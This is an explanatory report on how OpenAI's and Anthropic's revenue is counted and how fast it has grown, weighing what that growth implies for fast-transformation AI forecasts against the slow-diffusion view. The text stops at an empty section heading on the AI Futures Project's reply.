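# AI company revenue growth as evidence on how fast AI will transform the economy

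## How AI companies' revenue is counted and how fast it has grown

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the two largest companies whose main business is selling access to AI models. Some customers pay a monthly subscription. Others, mostly software developers and large firms, pay per token (a small unit of text or code that a model reads or writes). The two companies' combined revenue was running at about $2 billion a year at the end of 2023 and more than $120 billion a year by the autumn of 2026. Such fast growth is unusual. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year, and that the industry's mature giants have lately grown by 20–30%.

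People disagree about what such growth implies for the rest of the economy. The fast-transformation view, common among AI company insiders and some forecasters, is that AI will automate most cognitive work within a few years and that the revenue is an early sign of this. The slow-diffusion view is that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier general technologies did, because adoption is slow, and that a popular product can grow very fast while it spreads and then level off. Both sides rely on the same few figures, but most headline figures are not revenue in the accounting sense, and the two companies count the same kind of sale differently.

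### Run rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books in a period under accounting rules, as in its audited accounts. A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $1 billion in June has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the other eleven months. No accounting standard defines how to calculate a run rate. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected Anthropic's announcements on his blog, says the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The revenue included can also vary. When OpenAI announced $10 billion of recurring revenue in June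 2025, its spokesperson said the figure excluded licensing income from Microsoft and one-off deals (Finance News Network, *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue*, 2025).

The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds the revenue it has booked. Suppose a company's run rate grows by the same percentage every day, from $1 billion on 1 January to $9 billion on 31 December. It triples in each half of the year, so it reaches $3 billion at midyear. Revenue for the year equals the average run rate, which for smooth exponential growth is the rise divided by the natural logarithm of the multiple: (9 − 1) / ln 9 = 8 / 2.197, or about $3.6 billion. Nearly half of that revenue comes in the last quarter.

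These were Anthropic's own run rates, in round numbers, at the start and end of 2025. Its audited revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. That is about a quarter more than the smooth curve gives. Most of the difference is probably because the run rate rose somewhat faster early in the year, and more slowly later, than the smooth curve assumes. A straight-line rise from $1 billion to $9 billion would give $5 billion in revenue, so a moderate change in the curve's shape would be enough. Revenue in the first half of the year fits this explanation, since Anthropic booked $1.16 billion from January to June and the smooth curve gives $0.91 billion.

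The same calculation comes close to Anthropic's audited revenue for 2024, although its inputs come from a weak source. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's profile, puts Anthropic's run rate at about $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those points would produce $374 million of revenue, and the audited figure is $386 million. Anthropic's run rates are a loose measure, but so far they have agreed fairly well with its accounts.

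Run rates still aren't directly comparable to another company's annual revenue. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion, twice the roughly $35 billion in revenue it had booked over the preceding twelve months. The $35 billion is calculated by multiplying the 5,300 employees by the $6.6 million of revenue per employee given in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

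### Gross and net reporting

Many businesses buy AI models through their existing account with a cloud company. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the model's developer. Such sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

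Suppose a customer buys $100 of an AI company's services through a cloud company. Under gross reporting, the AI company records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, it records only the share it receives. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic reports gross, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, an analyst firm's commentary, estimates that OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar sold through a cloud partner. On that estimate, a $100 purchase reported net would add about $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while the same purchase from Anthropic would add $100 to Anthropic's.

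Both companies are following accounting rules. Francine McKenna, a professor of accounting, told Axios that the choice depends on which party is the principal in the sale and which is the agent, based on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as its sales channel. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

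The size of this effect on Anthropic's revenue is less certain. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its figure by 6–10%. Data in the prospectus suggest the reduction could be larger. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is about 17% of the $16.3 billion of revenue in the later period, though some of that money may have gone to partners other than the cloud companies. A reduction of 6–17% would lower Anthropic's September run rate from $71 billion to between $59 billion and $67 billion, compared with close to $50 billion for OpenAI at the time.

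Converting in the other direction, from OpenAI's net figure to a gross one, could make a much bigger difference, because OpenAI leaves out most of the customer's payment and not just a fee. This may also explain two conflicting reports of OpenAI's revenue. In late September 2026 several news outlets put its run rate at nearly $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing documents OpenAI had shared with investors, reported that the company's own figure was approaching $50 billion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*, the newspaper's source attributed the higher figure to OpenAI's own investors, who had tried to produce a number comparable with Anthropic's. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) relays a similar explanation from a person who spoke to CNBC, which had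 reported $68 billion. That person said the higher figure counted partner sales gross. If OpenAI's share is 20%, a $20 billion gap would mean about $25 billion a year of partner sales, of which OpenAI books $5 billion.

But there are other explanations for the $68 billion figure. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and the investors applied this to a base of $40 billion from August. That calculation gives exactly $68 billion and doesn't involve cloud partners. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. The two companies were about level in September on a gross basis only if the partner-sales explanation is right. The $50 billion figure is much better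 supported, since OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, confirmed it in an interview in November.

The counting convention affects the growth rate of revenue far less than its size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue a year earlier. Its sales, marketing and partnership costs in the earlier period totaled $120 million, so partner fees were at most that much. Subtracting the fees from both periods still gives a multiple of 12 or 13.

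### The figures since 2023

Anthropic's revenue is now much better documented than OpenAI's, because Anthropic has gone public and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Anthropic's prospectus contains audited revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts but not the interim ones, so this report treats Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026 as company-stated. NDTV Profit reported the two latest run rates from the company's disclosures. Before the filing, the quarterly figures came from investor documents. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) described those documents, and the filing later confirmed the figures.

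OpenAI's early figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), a compilation of executives' statements, press releases and media reports that Epoch AI calls noisy. Most of the later figures come from anonymous sources. These include the end-2025 and February 2026 run rates in The Business Times' *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualised revenue, The Information reports*, the August figure in Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) and the third-quarter revenue in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* gives the second-quarter figure without a source. The first-quarter figure is even weaker, since *Anthropic's S-1*, by the private-share trading platform Augment, repeats it from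 The Information.

In the table, "company" marks figures that the company stated, "unnamed" marks figures from unnamed sources, and "press" marks figures that a publication or analyst compiled or gave without an origin. The totals combine figures that use different accounting bases.

| Measure and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2023 | $2B (press) | $0.09B (press) | $2.1B | Epoch AI; InterCapital; You and Bye |
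| Run rate, end of 2024 | $5.5B (press) | $1B (press) | $6.5B | Finance News Network; You and Bye |
| Run rate, August 2025 | $13B (press) | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $21.4B (unnamed) | $9B (company) | $30B | The Business Times; Willison |
| Run rate, February 2026 | over $25B (unnamed) | $14B (company) | $39B | The Business Times; Augment |
| Run rate, about 1 April 2026 | – | over $30B (company) | $55B (press) | Willison; You and Bye |
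| Run rate, May 2026 | – | over $47B (company) | – | Willison |
| Run rate, end of July to mid-August 2026 | over $40B (unnamed) | $65B (unnamed) | $105B | Financial Express; Mint; You and Bye |
| Run rate, 30 September 2026 | close to $50B (company) | $71B (company) | $121B | Hindustan Times; NDTV Profit |
| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | – | $81B (company) | – | NDTV Profit |
| Run rate, 30 November 2026 | $50B (unnamed) | – | – | Hindustan Times |
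| Revenue, 2023 | – | $41M (audited) | – | Anthropic |
| Revenue, 2024 | – | $386M (audited) | – | Anthropic |
| Revenue, 2025 | – | $4.59B (audited) | – | Anthropic |
| Revenue, January–March 2026 | $5.7B (unnamed) | $4.73B (company) | $10.4B | Augment; Lipschultz and Metz |
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7B (press) | $11.56B (company) | $18.3B | Mint; Financial Express |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10B (unnamed) | $16.96B (company) | $27.0B | The Straits Times; Financial Express |

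Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, three and a half times its revenue in all of 2025. Its quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, though Anthropic's figure is gross and OpenAI's is net. OpenAI's latest figure, for the end of November, is about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

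Other companies that only develop AI models are much smaller. You and Bye found that each had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, including the Chinese laboratories, France's Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI before SpaceX acquired it. Google and Meta also build leading models, but inside much larger businesses. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that generative AI as a whole was bringing in about $175 billion in revenue a year as of June 2026, with double counting removed.

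### Annual multiples

The annual multiple is revenue at the end of a year divided by revenue at its start, so 3x means that revenue tripled. For a period of any other length, it is the ratio of ending to starting revenue, raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. For example, if revenue grows 25% in three months and keeps growing at that rate for a year, the annual multiple is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4x.

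| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.8x | about 11x | 3.1x |
| 2025 | 3.9x | 9x | 4.7x |
| End of 2025 to summer 2026, yearly pace | 2.9x | about 30x | 7.5x |
| End of July to end of October 2026, yearly pace | about 2.4x | 2.4x | 2.4x |

The combined multiples for the first three periods come from You and Bye, who prefer the combined series because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking a rival that started out much larger. The 30x for Anthropic in early 2026 annualizes a 7.2x rise, from $9 billion to $65 billion, in seven months. Growth has not been that fast over any full year, and the figure is so high mostly because it compounds a short burst of growth over twelve months.

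OpenAI's growth has been much more even. Epoch AI fitted two models to its run rates, one with a constant growth rate and one that allowed the rate to change once, and used a criterion that penalises the more complicated model to choose between them. The data favoured a change at the end of 2023. OpenAI's run rate grew at 13.8x a year from March 2023 until then, and at 3.2x a year (90% interval 3.0x to 3.4x) from then to August 2025. It grew at almost the same pace, 3.1x a year, from the end of 2025 to the end of September 2026, and was then flat for two months.

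Growth in the two companies' combined run rate had begun to slow before the autumn. You and Bye note that the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Growth therefore fell from roughly 11x a year to 7x, though they warn against taking such calculations literally because the dates and amounts are so uncertain.

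Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4x a year. The first figure comes from people who spoke to Reuters and the second from the company itself, so outsiders can't be sure that both were calculated the same way. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion allows a partial check. If the run rate is one month's revenue times twelve, September's $71 billion run rate means revenue of $5.9 billion that month, which leaves $11.0 billion for July and August together. If revenue also rose each month, July's run rate was between about $61 billion and $66 billion. The reported $65 billion is near the top of that range. If the true figure was at the bottom, the pace since July would be about 3x a year.

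Growth rates over shorter periods are close to useless. Anthropic's run rate grew at an annualized rate of 1.7x between the end of July and the end of September, then at an annualized 4.9x in October. The last row for OpenAI and for the two companies combined is even less reliable, because it treats "over $40 billion" as $40 billion at the end of July and assumes that OpenAI was at $50 billion at the end of October, between two reports of about that amount.

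Recognised revenue reacts later than the run rate because quarterly revenue averages over three months. Anthropic's recognised revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach 4.6x in a year, nearly double the pace of the run rate since July. Third-quarter growth was faster than that pace because it still reflected much of the surge in May and June. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, and the flat months that followed will first appear in its fourth-quarter revenue.

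## Why some forecasters read revenue growth as a sign of rapid transformation

Most forecasts of AI progress rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Developers know which benchmarks attract attention and can train their models on similar material, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers must decide that a model is worth the money. You and Bye write that the two companies' sales, almost $10 billion a month by August 2026, put "a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI". A reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts drew a similar contrast when assessing *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The reviewer discounted the scenario's record on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which have no direct link to real-world ability, but noted that its revenue forecast had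 come fairly close.

Revenue also has a natural upper limit, the size of the economy. Nobody knows what benchmark score an AI would need before it could do most cognitive work, but revenue of $10 trillion a year is easier to interpret because it is roughly a tenth of the world's output. A company earning that much would have to sell to nearly every industry. Supporters of the argument think an AI that lacked some major human skill couldn't manage this, because it couldn't do any job that needs the skill. They are more confident that a company with an AI that could replace most professionals would soon earn enormous sums. If so, a long stall in revenue would be good evidence that no company had built such an AI.

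### Dating an automated coder from revenue

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has used this reasoning to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based its forecast on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

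Time horizons turned out to be a poor guide, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs or whether the trend will speed up. One setting in the group's model controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing this setting alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), a note from the nonprofit that measures time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding speed-up, which is how much faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI.

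The revenue method starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's ability that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The authors fit the leading model developer's run rate as an exponential function of ECI:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / s)

Here E₀ and R₀ are the current ECI and run rate, E is a future ECI, R is the run rate that goes with it, and s is the number of ECI points that accompany a tenfold rise in revenue, about 15 so far. The forecasters then project ECI forward, which in August they put at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Next they guess how much the leading company will be earning when the automated coder arrives. The forecast date is when the projected run rate reaches that guess.

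With ECI rising 15 points a year and s at 15, revenue grows 10x a year, so extrapolating revenue directly over time would give the same projection. The two methods give different projections when the pace of AI progress changes. If data-centre construction slows, the model projects slower growth in ECI and therefore in revenue. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the model projects faster growth in both.

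The authors don't expect revenue to keep growing 10x a year, and their median estimates for current growth are 5–7x a year. At those rates, their formula implies that a tenfold rise in revenue takes about 18 to 21 ECI points. They give two reasons for caution. First, a company's revenue also depends on its margin and on the share of its compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on) that it devotes to customers. Anthropic could raise both while it was small, but neither can rise forever. Second, even if both stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI.

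Suppose an automated coder arrives when the leading company's run rate reaches $1 trillion, a round number chosen here for illustration. Starting from Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026, revenue would reach that threshold in October 2027 if it grew 10x a year, and between December 2027 and April 2028 if it grew 5–7x. If the right threshold were $3 trillion, the date would be only seven or eight months later at 5–7x. A large part of the method's appeal is that a bad guess about the threshold has little effect on the date while revenue is growing quickly. At 2.4x a year, Anthropic's approximate pace since July, the same mistake would make the date 15 months too early.

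### Three methods and one answer

The group gives more weight to coding speed-up than to revenue, because it is easier to estimate the speed-up an automated coder implies than the revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, estimated that AI was already making programmers at AI companies 2x as fast, and that the excess over 1x was doubling every five months. He estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speed-up. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so he would expect the automated coder in May 2028.

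The inputs to that calculation are uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the first number is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Revenue is easier to measure than these speed-ups, but it is much less closely connected to coding.

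Kokotajlo was "struck by the fact" that time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. His overall median for the automated coder was November 2027, compared with mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published before the group used revenue. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

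The agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three feed into the same model of compute and research progress, and an error there would shift all three dates. The same people also chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The three forecasters' dates differ far more than the dates from Kokotajlo's three methods. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

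### The November update

The group's forecasts moved much further three months later, mostly for reasons other than revenue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

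The biggest single source for Lifland and his co-authors was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3x to 3x also plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

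The paper lists six approaches to forecasting the superhuman researcher, and revenue isn't among them. One approach reuses the August model and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, so the earlier revenue inputs may still have some indirect influence. The others extrapolate measures such as research skill, staff reports of speed-up and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated.

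Outsiders can check much less of this evidence than of Anthropic's accounts. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report because, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, it was proprietary and could help competitors. Some people who accept the report think the AI Futures Project has gone too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

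METR's finding creates a problem for the revenue method. If the leading company's ECI now rises by 30 points a year, instead of the 15 assumed in the August model, the formula squares the growth rate, from 5–7x a year to 25–49x. Anthropic's run rate has not grown nearly that fast since July.

One possible explanation is that most of the acceleration is in models customers can't buy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only after adding Anthropic's internal models. A shortage of compute for serving customers could also hold sales back. Under either explanation, revenue would still be linked to capability, but it would respond late, perhaps too late to give much warning of an automated coder.

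### Larsen's argument

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made a simpler argument in 2026 that leaves out capability scores altogether. He uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the humans would. His argument runs:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown 10x a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and it may keep growing at this rate.
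2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. Therefore AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic would reach $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it would reach $10 trillion.

Larsen says he takes the argument seriously, though he expects revenue growth to slow. He is more comfortable with the revenue range because he thinks revenue follows AI's real-world effects more directly than training compute or benchmark scores do.

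Anthropic's revenue fits the claim of 10x growth well. Audited revenue rose 9.4x in 2024 and 11.9x in 2025, and the run rate rose 9x in the first ten months of 2026. Even at the slower pace since July, the run rate would end the year near $94 billion, just over ten times its starting level.

To grow 10x in a year, a company has to average 78% growth per quarter. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter, well below that rate.

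Kokotajlo raised a more basic objection to Larsen. Revenue equals the compute that serves customers multiplied by the revenue earned per unit of that compute. Anthropic had grown partly by moving more of its compute to customers, which it can't do indefinitely. He expected its total compute to only about triple in 2027, so for revenue to rise tenfold, the price customers pay per unit would have to more than triple that year and more than triple again in 2028. He was surprised when Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but he stood by the objection. Better models might justify the higher prices, but competition pushes prices down because customers can switch to a rival that charges less.

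Larsen also applies one company's growth rate to a threshold meant for whichever company is ahead. OpenAI was ahead at the end of 2025. The leader's run rate grew from $2 billion at the end of 2023 (OpenAI) to $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (Anthropic), or 3.7x a year. The true pace was probably a little lower, because the series switches from OpenAI's net figures to Anthropic's gross ones. If Anthropic grew 10x a year until the end of 2028 while OpenAI grew 3x, Anthropic would end up about 17 times as large as OpenAI.

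The next table starts from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and shows roughly when it would reach three levels.

| Yearly growth | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x (Larsen) | late 2026 | end of 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 6x (middle of the AI Futures Project's range) | late 2026 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 3.7x (leading company since 2023) | end of 2026 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
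| 2.4x (Anthropic, July to October 2026) | early 2027 | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |

The top of Larsen's range for revenue at AGI is 100 times the bottom. A company whose revenue grows 10x a year would cross that range in two years, which makes the forecast look precise, but at 2.4x a year it would take more than five.

Larsen set the low end of the range at $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely to him, so he assumed the earliest date in his conclusion rather than deriving it from revenue. Critics pointed out that $100 billion isn't extraordinary for a large company, since Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion. A defender replied that a retailer's revenue mostly reflects its share of what people already buy, whereas AI companies are creating a new kind of spending. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why AGI should arrive at $100 billion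 rather than $5 trillion.

Larsen has a better reason for the high end. He argues that if one company earned about a tenth of current world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn between half and all of that output, which is hard to imagine without AGI. Some critics still think that an AI only slightly better than today's could bring in $10 trillion, given another decade to spread through law, medicine and engineering, with much physical work still left to people. One supporter accepted this and narrowed the claim to the next few years. If a company reached $10 trillion by 2029, businesses wouldn't have had time to rebuild themselves around a mediocre product, so the AI would have to be good enough to do professional jobs without such changes. This version of the argument depends mostly on the speed of growth, so reaching the same revenue in 2036 would be much weaker evidence.

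Lifland has objected that the logarithm of revenue need not follow a straight line, and that the same reasoning gives different answers for OpenAI and Nvidia. Continuing OpenAI's trend of about 3.2x a year from the end of 2025 puts AGI between spring 2027 and spring 2031. Nvidia, the chip designer, has already passed $100 billion and has kept doubling each year, so its predicted period for AGI has already begun and would last six or seven years. Larsen could fairly exclude Nvidia because it doesn't sell AI models, and the AI Futures Project does exclude it, but excluding OpenAI is much harder to justify.

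Other critics called the argument circular. They said that if Anthropic can reach $10 trillion by 2028 only by building AGI, anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive by then should also doubt that the growth will continue, and Larsen has given them no separate reason to change their minds. One critic said that by the same reasoning, Uber's growth would eventually lead to half the world's population driving for it. Larsen's defenders answered that AI, unlike Uber, could in principle do every job that people do, so there is no obvious reason for the trend to stop early.

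That answer shows only that continued growth is possible. The critics are right that a projected $10 trillion can't be evidence for AGI, but revenue that companies have already earned can be evidence if people who expect AGI soon would have predicted more of it than people who don't.

### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye extend the trend for the two companies combined. If their revenue keeps tripling each year, it will rise roughly tenfold every two years. Their combined run rate was about $100 billion in August 2026 and the world economy is about a thousand times larger, so their revenue would equal the size of the world economy after three tenfold rises, which would take six years. On the same trend, the largest AI developers' revenue would match that of the biggest technology companies within one or two years, and would match the amount the world economy now adds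 each year in less than four.

You and Bye say they derived the six-year result "very naively" and that it isn't a reasonable forecast. It leaves out growth in the rest of the economy, and it compares AI company revenue, which includes whatever the company pays to suppliers, with world output, which counts only the value added at each stage of production. An AI company that takes in $100 and spends $60 on outside computing has added about $40. Revenue may also understate AI's contribution to economic output, because customers may gain far more from a model than they pay for it.

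By this calculation, either revenue stops tripling each year within about six years, or AI will have reshaped the economy. According to You and Bye, each year without a slowdown could be read as evidence that AI is "defying gravity". The deadline depends on the growth rate. The gap closes in three years at 10x a year, in about eight at 2.4x, and in ten at 2x.

### The loop from revenue to compute to better models

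Supporters of the fast-transformation view answer the objections above by arguing that revenue helps pay for its own growth, so growth need not run out by itself. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue and the investment it attracts buy more compute, and the compute produces better AI. Higher sales of an ordinary product don't improve it in this way.

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much the extra compute improves AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, k. Suppose compute rises in proportion to revenue, and every 15 ECI points bring a tenfold rise in revenue, as they have so far. A tenfold rise in revenue then leads to a further rise of 10^(k/15). If k is 15, the second rise is also tenfold and the loop keeps going. If k is 10, the loop fades, with a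 second rise of 4.6x and a third of 2.8x.

The model also includes software research, which raises ECI every year even when training compute stays the same. Revenue can therefore keep growing when k is below 15, and it grows faster if AI takes over part of the research. METR's report matters to the revenue argument because it suggests that the software half of the loop has begun to speed up. The calculation assumes that revenue grows because models improve, which is in dispute.

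Time and physical capacity also limit the loop. A company can sign up customers much faster than data centres can be built to serve them, and Kokotajlo estimated that Anthropic's compute would triple in 2027, which is far less than a tenfold rise. Serving customers and training new models also use the same chips, so when Anthropic raised revenue by giving customers a larger share of its compute, it left a smaller share for the training that was supposed to produce the next increase. Investors can ease the shortage by paying for compute before the revenue arrives, but they do so because they expect the growth to continue. If sales disappoint, they may invest less, which would mean less compute and slower improvement in later models.

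## Why others see ordinary technology diffusion

Supporters of the slow-diffusion view can accept every figure in AI companies' accounts, expect revenue to grow several times larger, and still doubt that AI is about to automate most cognitive work. They argue that a business can buy a tool in a day but may need decades to reorganise its work around it. They can also point out that, early on, growth that will level off looks almost exactly like growth that won't.

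### Four stages with different speeds

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known statement of this view. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they call it "normal" because they think it will change the economy through the same slow steps as earlier general technologies.

In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on*, Narayanan (2026) describes four steps in the diffusion of AI, using software as the example. First, models become more capable, which is happening fast. Second, companies build products on them, such as coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision. The third step is early adoption, in which people learn to use the products well. Many programmers began by telling an agent what they wanted and accepting whatever it produced, and have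 since developed more careful methods. The fourth is adaptation, in which firms, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan expects this last step to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software.

His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and gained little. The large gains came after they realised that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, so they could lay out the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and the whole change took about 40 years.

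A power company earns money as soon as a factory connects, even if the owner has not yet rearranged the machines to suit electric power. AI companies likewise earn revenue during the product and early-adoption stages. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, their sales could therefore grow tenfold when adaptation has hardly begun.

Software is the best place to check this, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for users. Releases are a crude measure, since one may contain far more than another, but the gap is very large.

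Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the software, which includes testing it and taking responsibility when it fails. AI has sped up the writing, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the rest would take as long as before, so a team could finish at most 1.5 times as much work in the same time. Earlier studies found that developers spend anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding, which would put the limit between 1.1 and 2.6 times.

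Many developers pay per token, so eight times as much code can bring an AI company far more revenue even if its customers release only 30% more software.

The employment figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite also show little upheaval so far. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State asks companies to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI contributed to the layoffs. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first full year ticked it. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of roughly 25,000 laid-off workers. The New York figures are weak evidence, because employers fill in the form themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI reduces employment mostly through slower hiring, which layoff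 notices don't record.

Unreliability is another reason high sales might not lead to much automation. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A business could hand over the tasks the first agent always gets right, but it would have to check everything the second one did. Narayanan's group tested models from three leading developers over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, agents sell mainly as tools for people who stay in charge. Reliability could improve quickly, and he expects automation to become easier if it does. He also makes a stronger claim, that people would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for it no matter how good the models became.

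Narayanan also wrote *Up the Stack* (2026) with Akash Kapur of Princeton and the think tank New America. They treat AI companies' current finances as a separate question from who will capture AI's value in the long run. If rival models become interchangeable, competition could push prices down and leave little profit. Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies will probably avoid this by continuing to sell finished products built on their models, though customers may then find it hard to leave. This strategy makes it harder to measure transformation by revenue, because an AI company that replaces another firm's software takes over money the customer was already spending. Its revenue can therefore rise without an equal rise in the work AI does.

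### The AI Futures Project's reply

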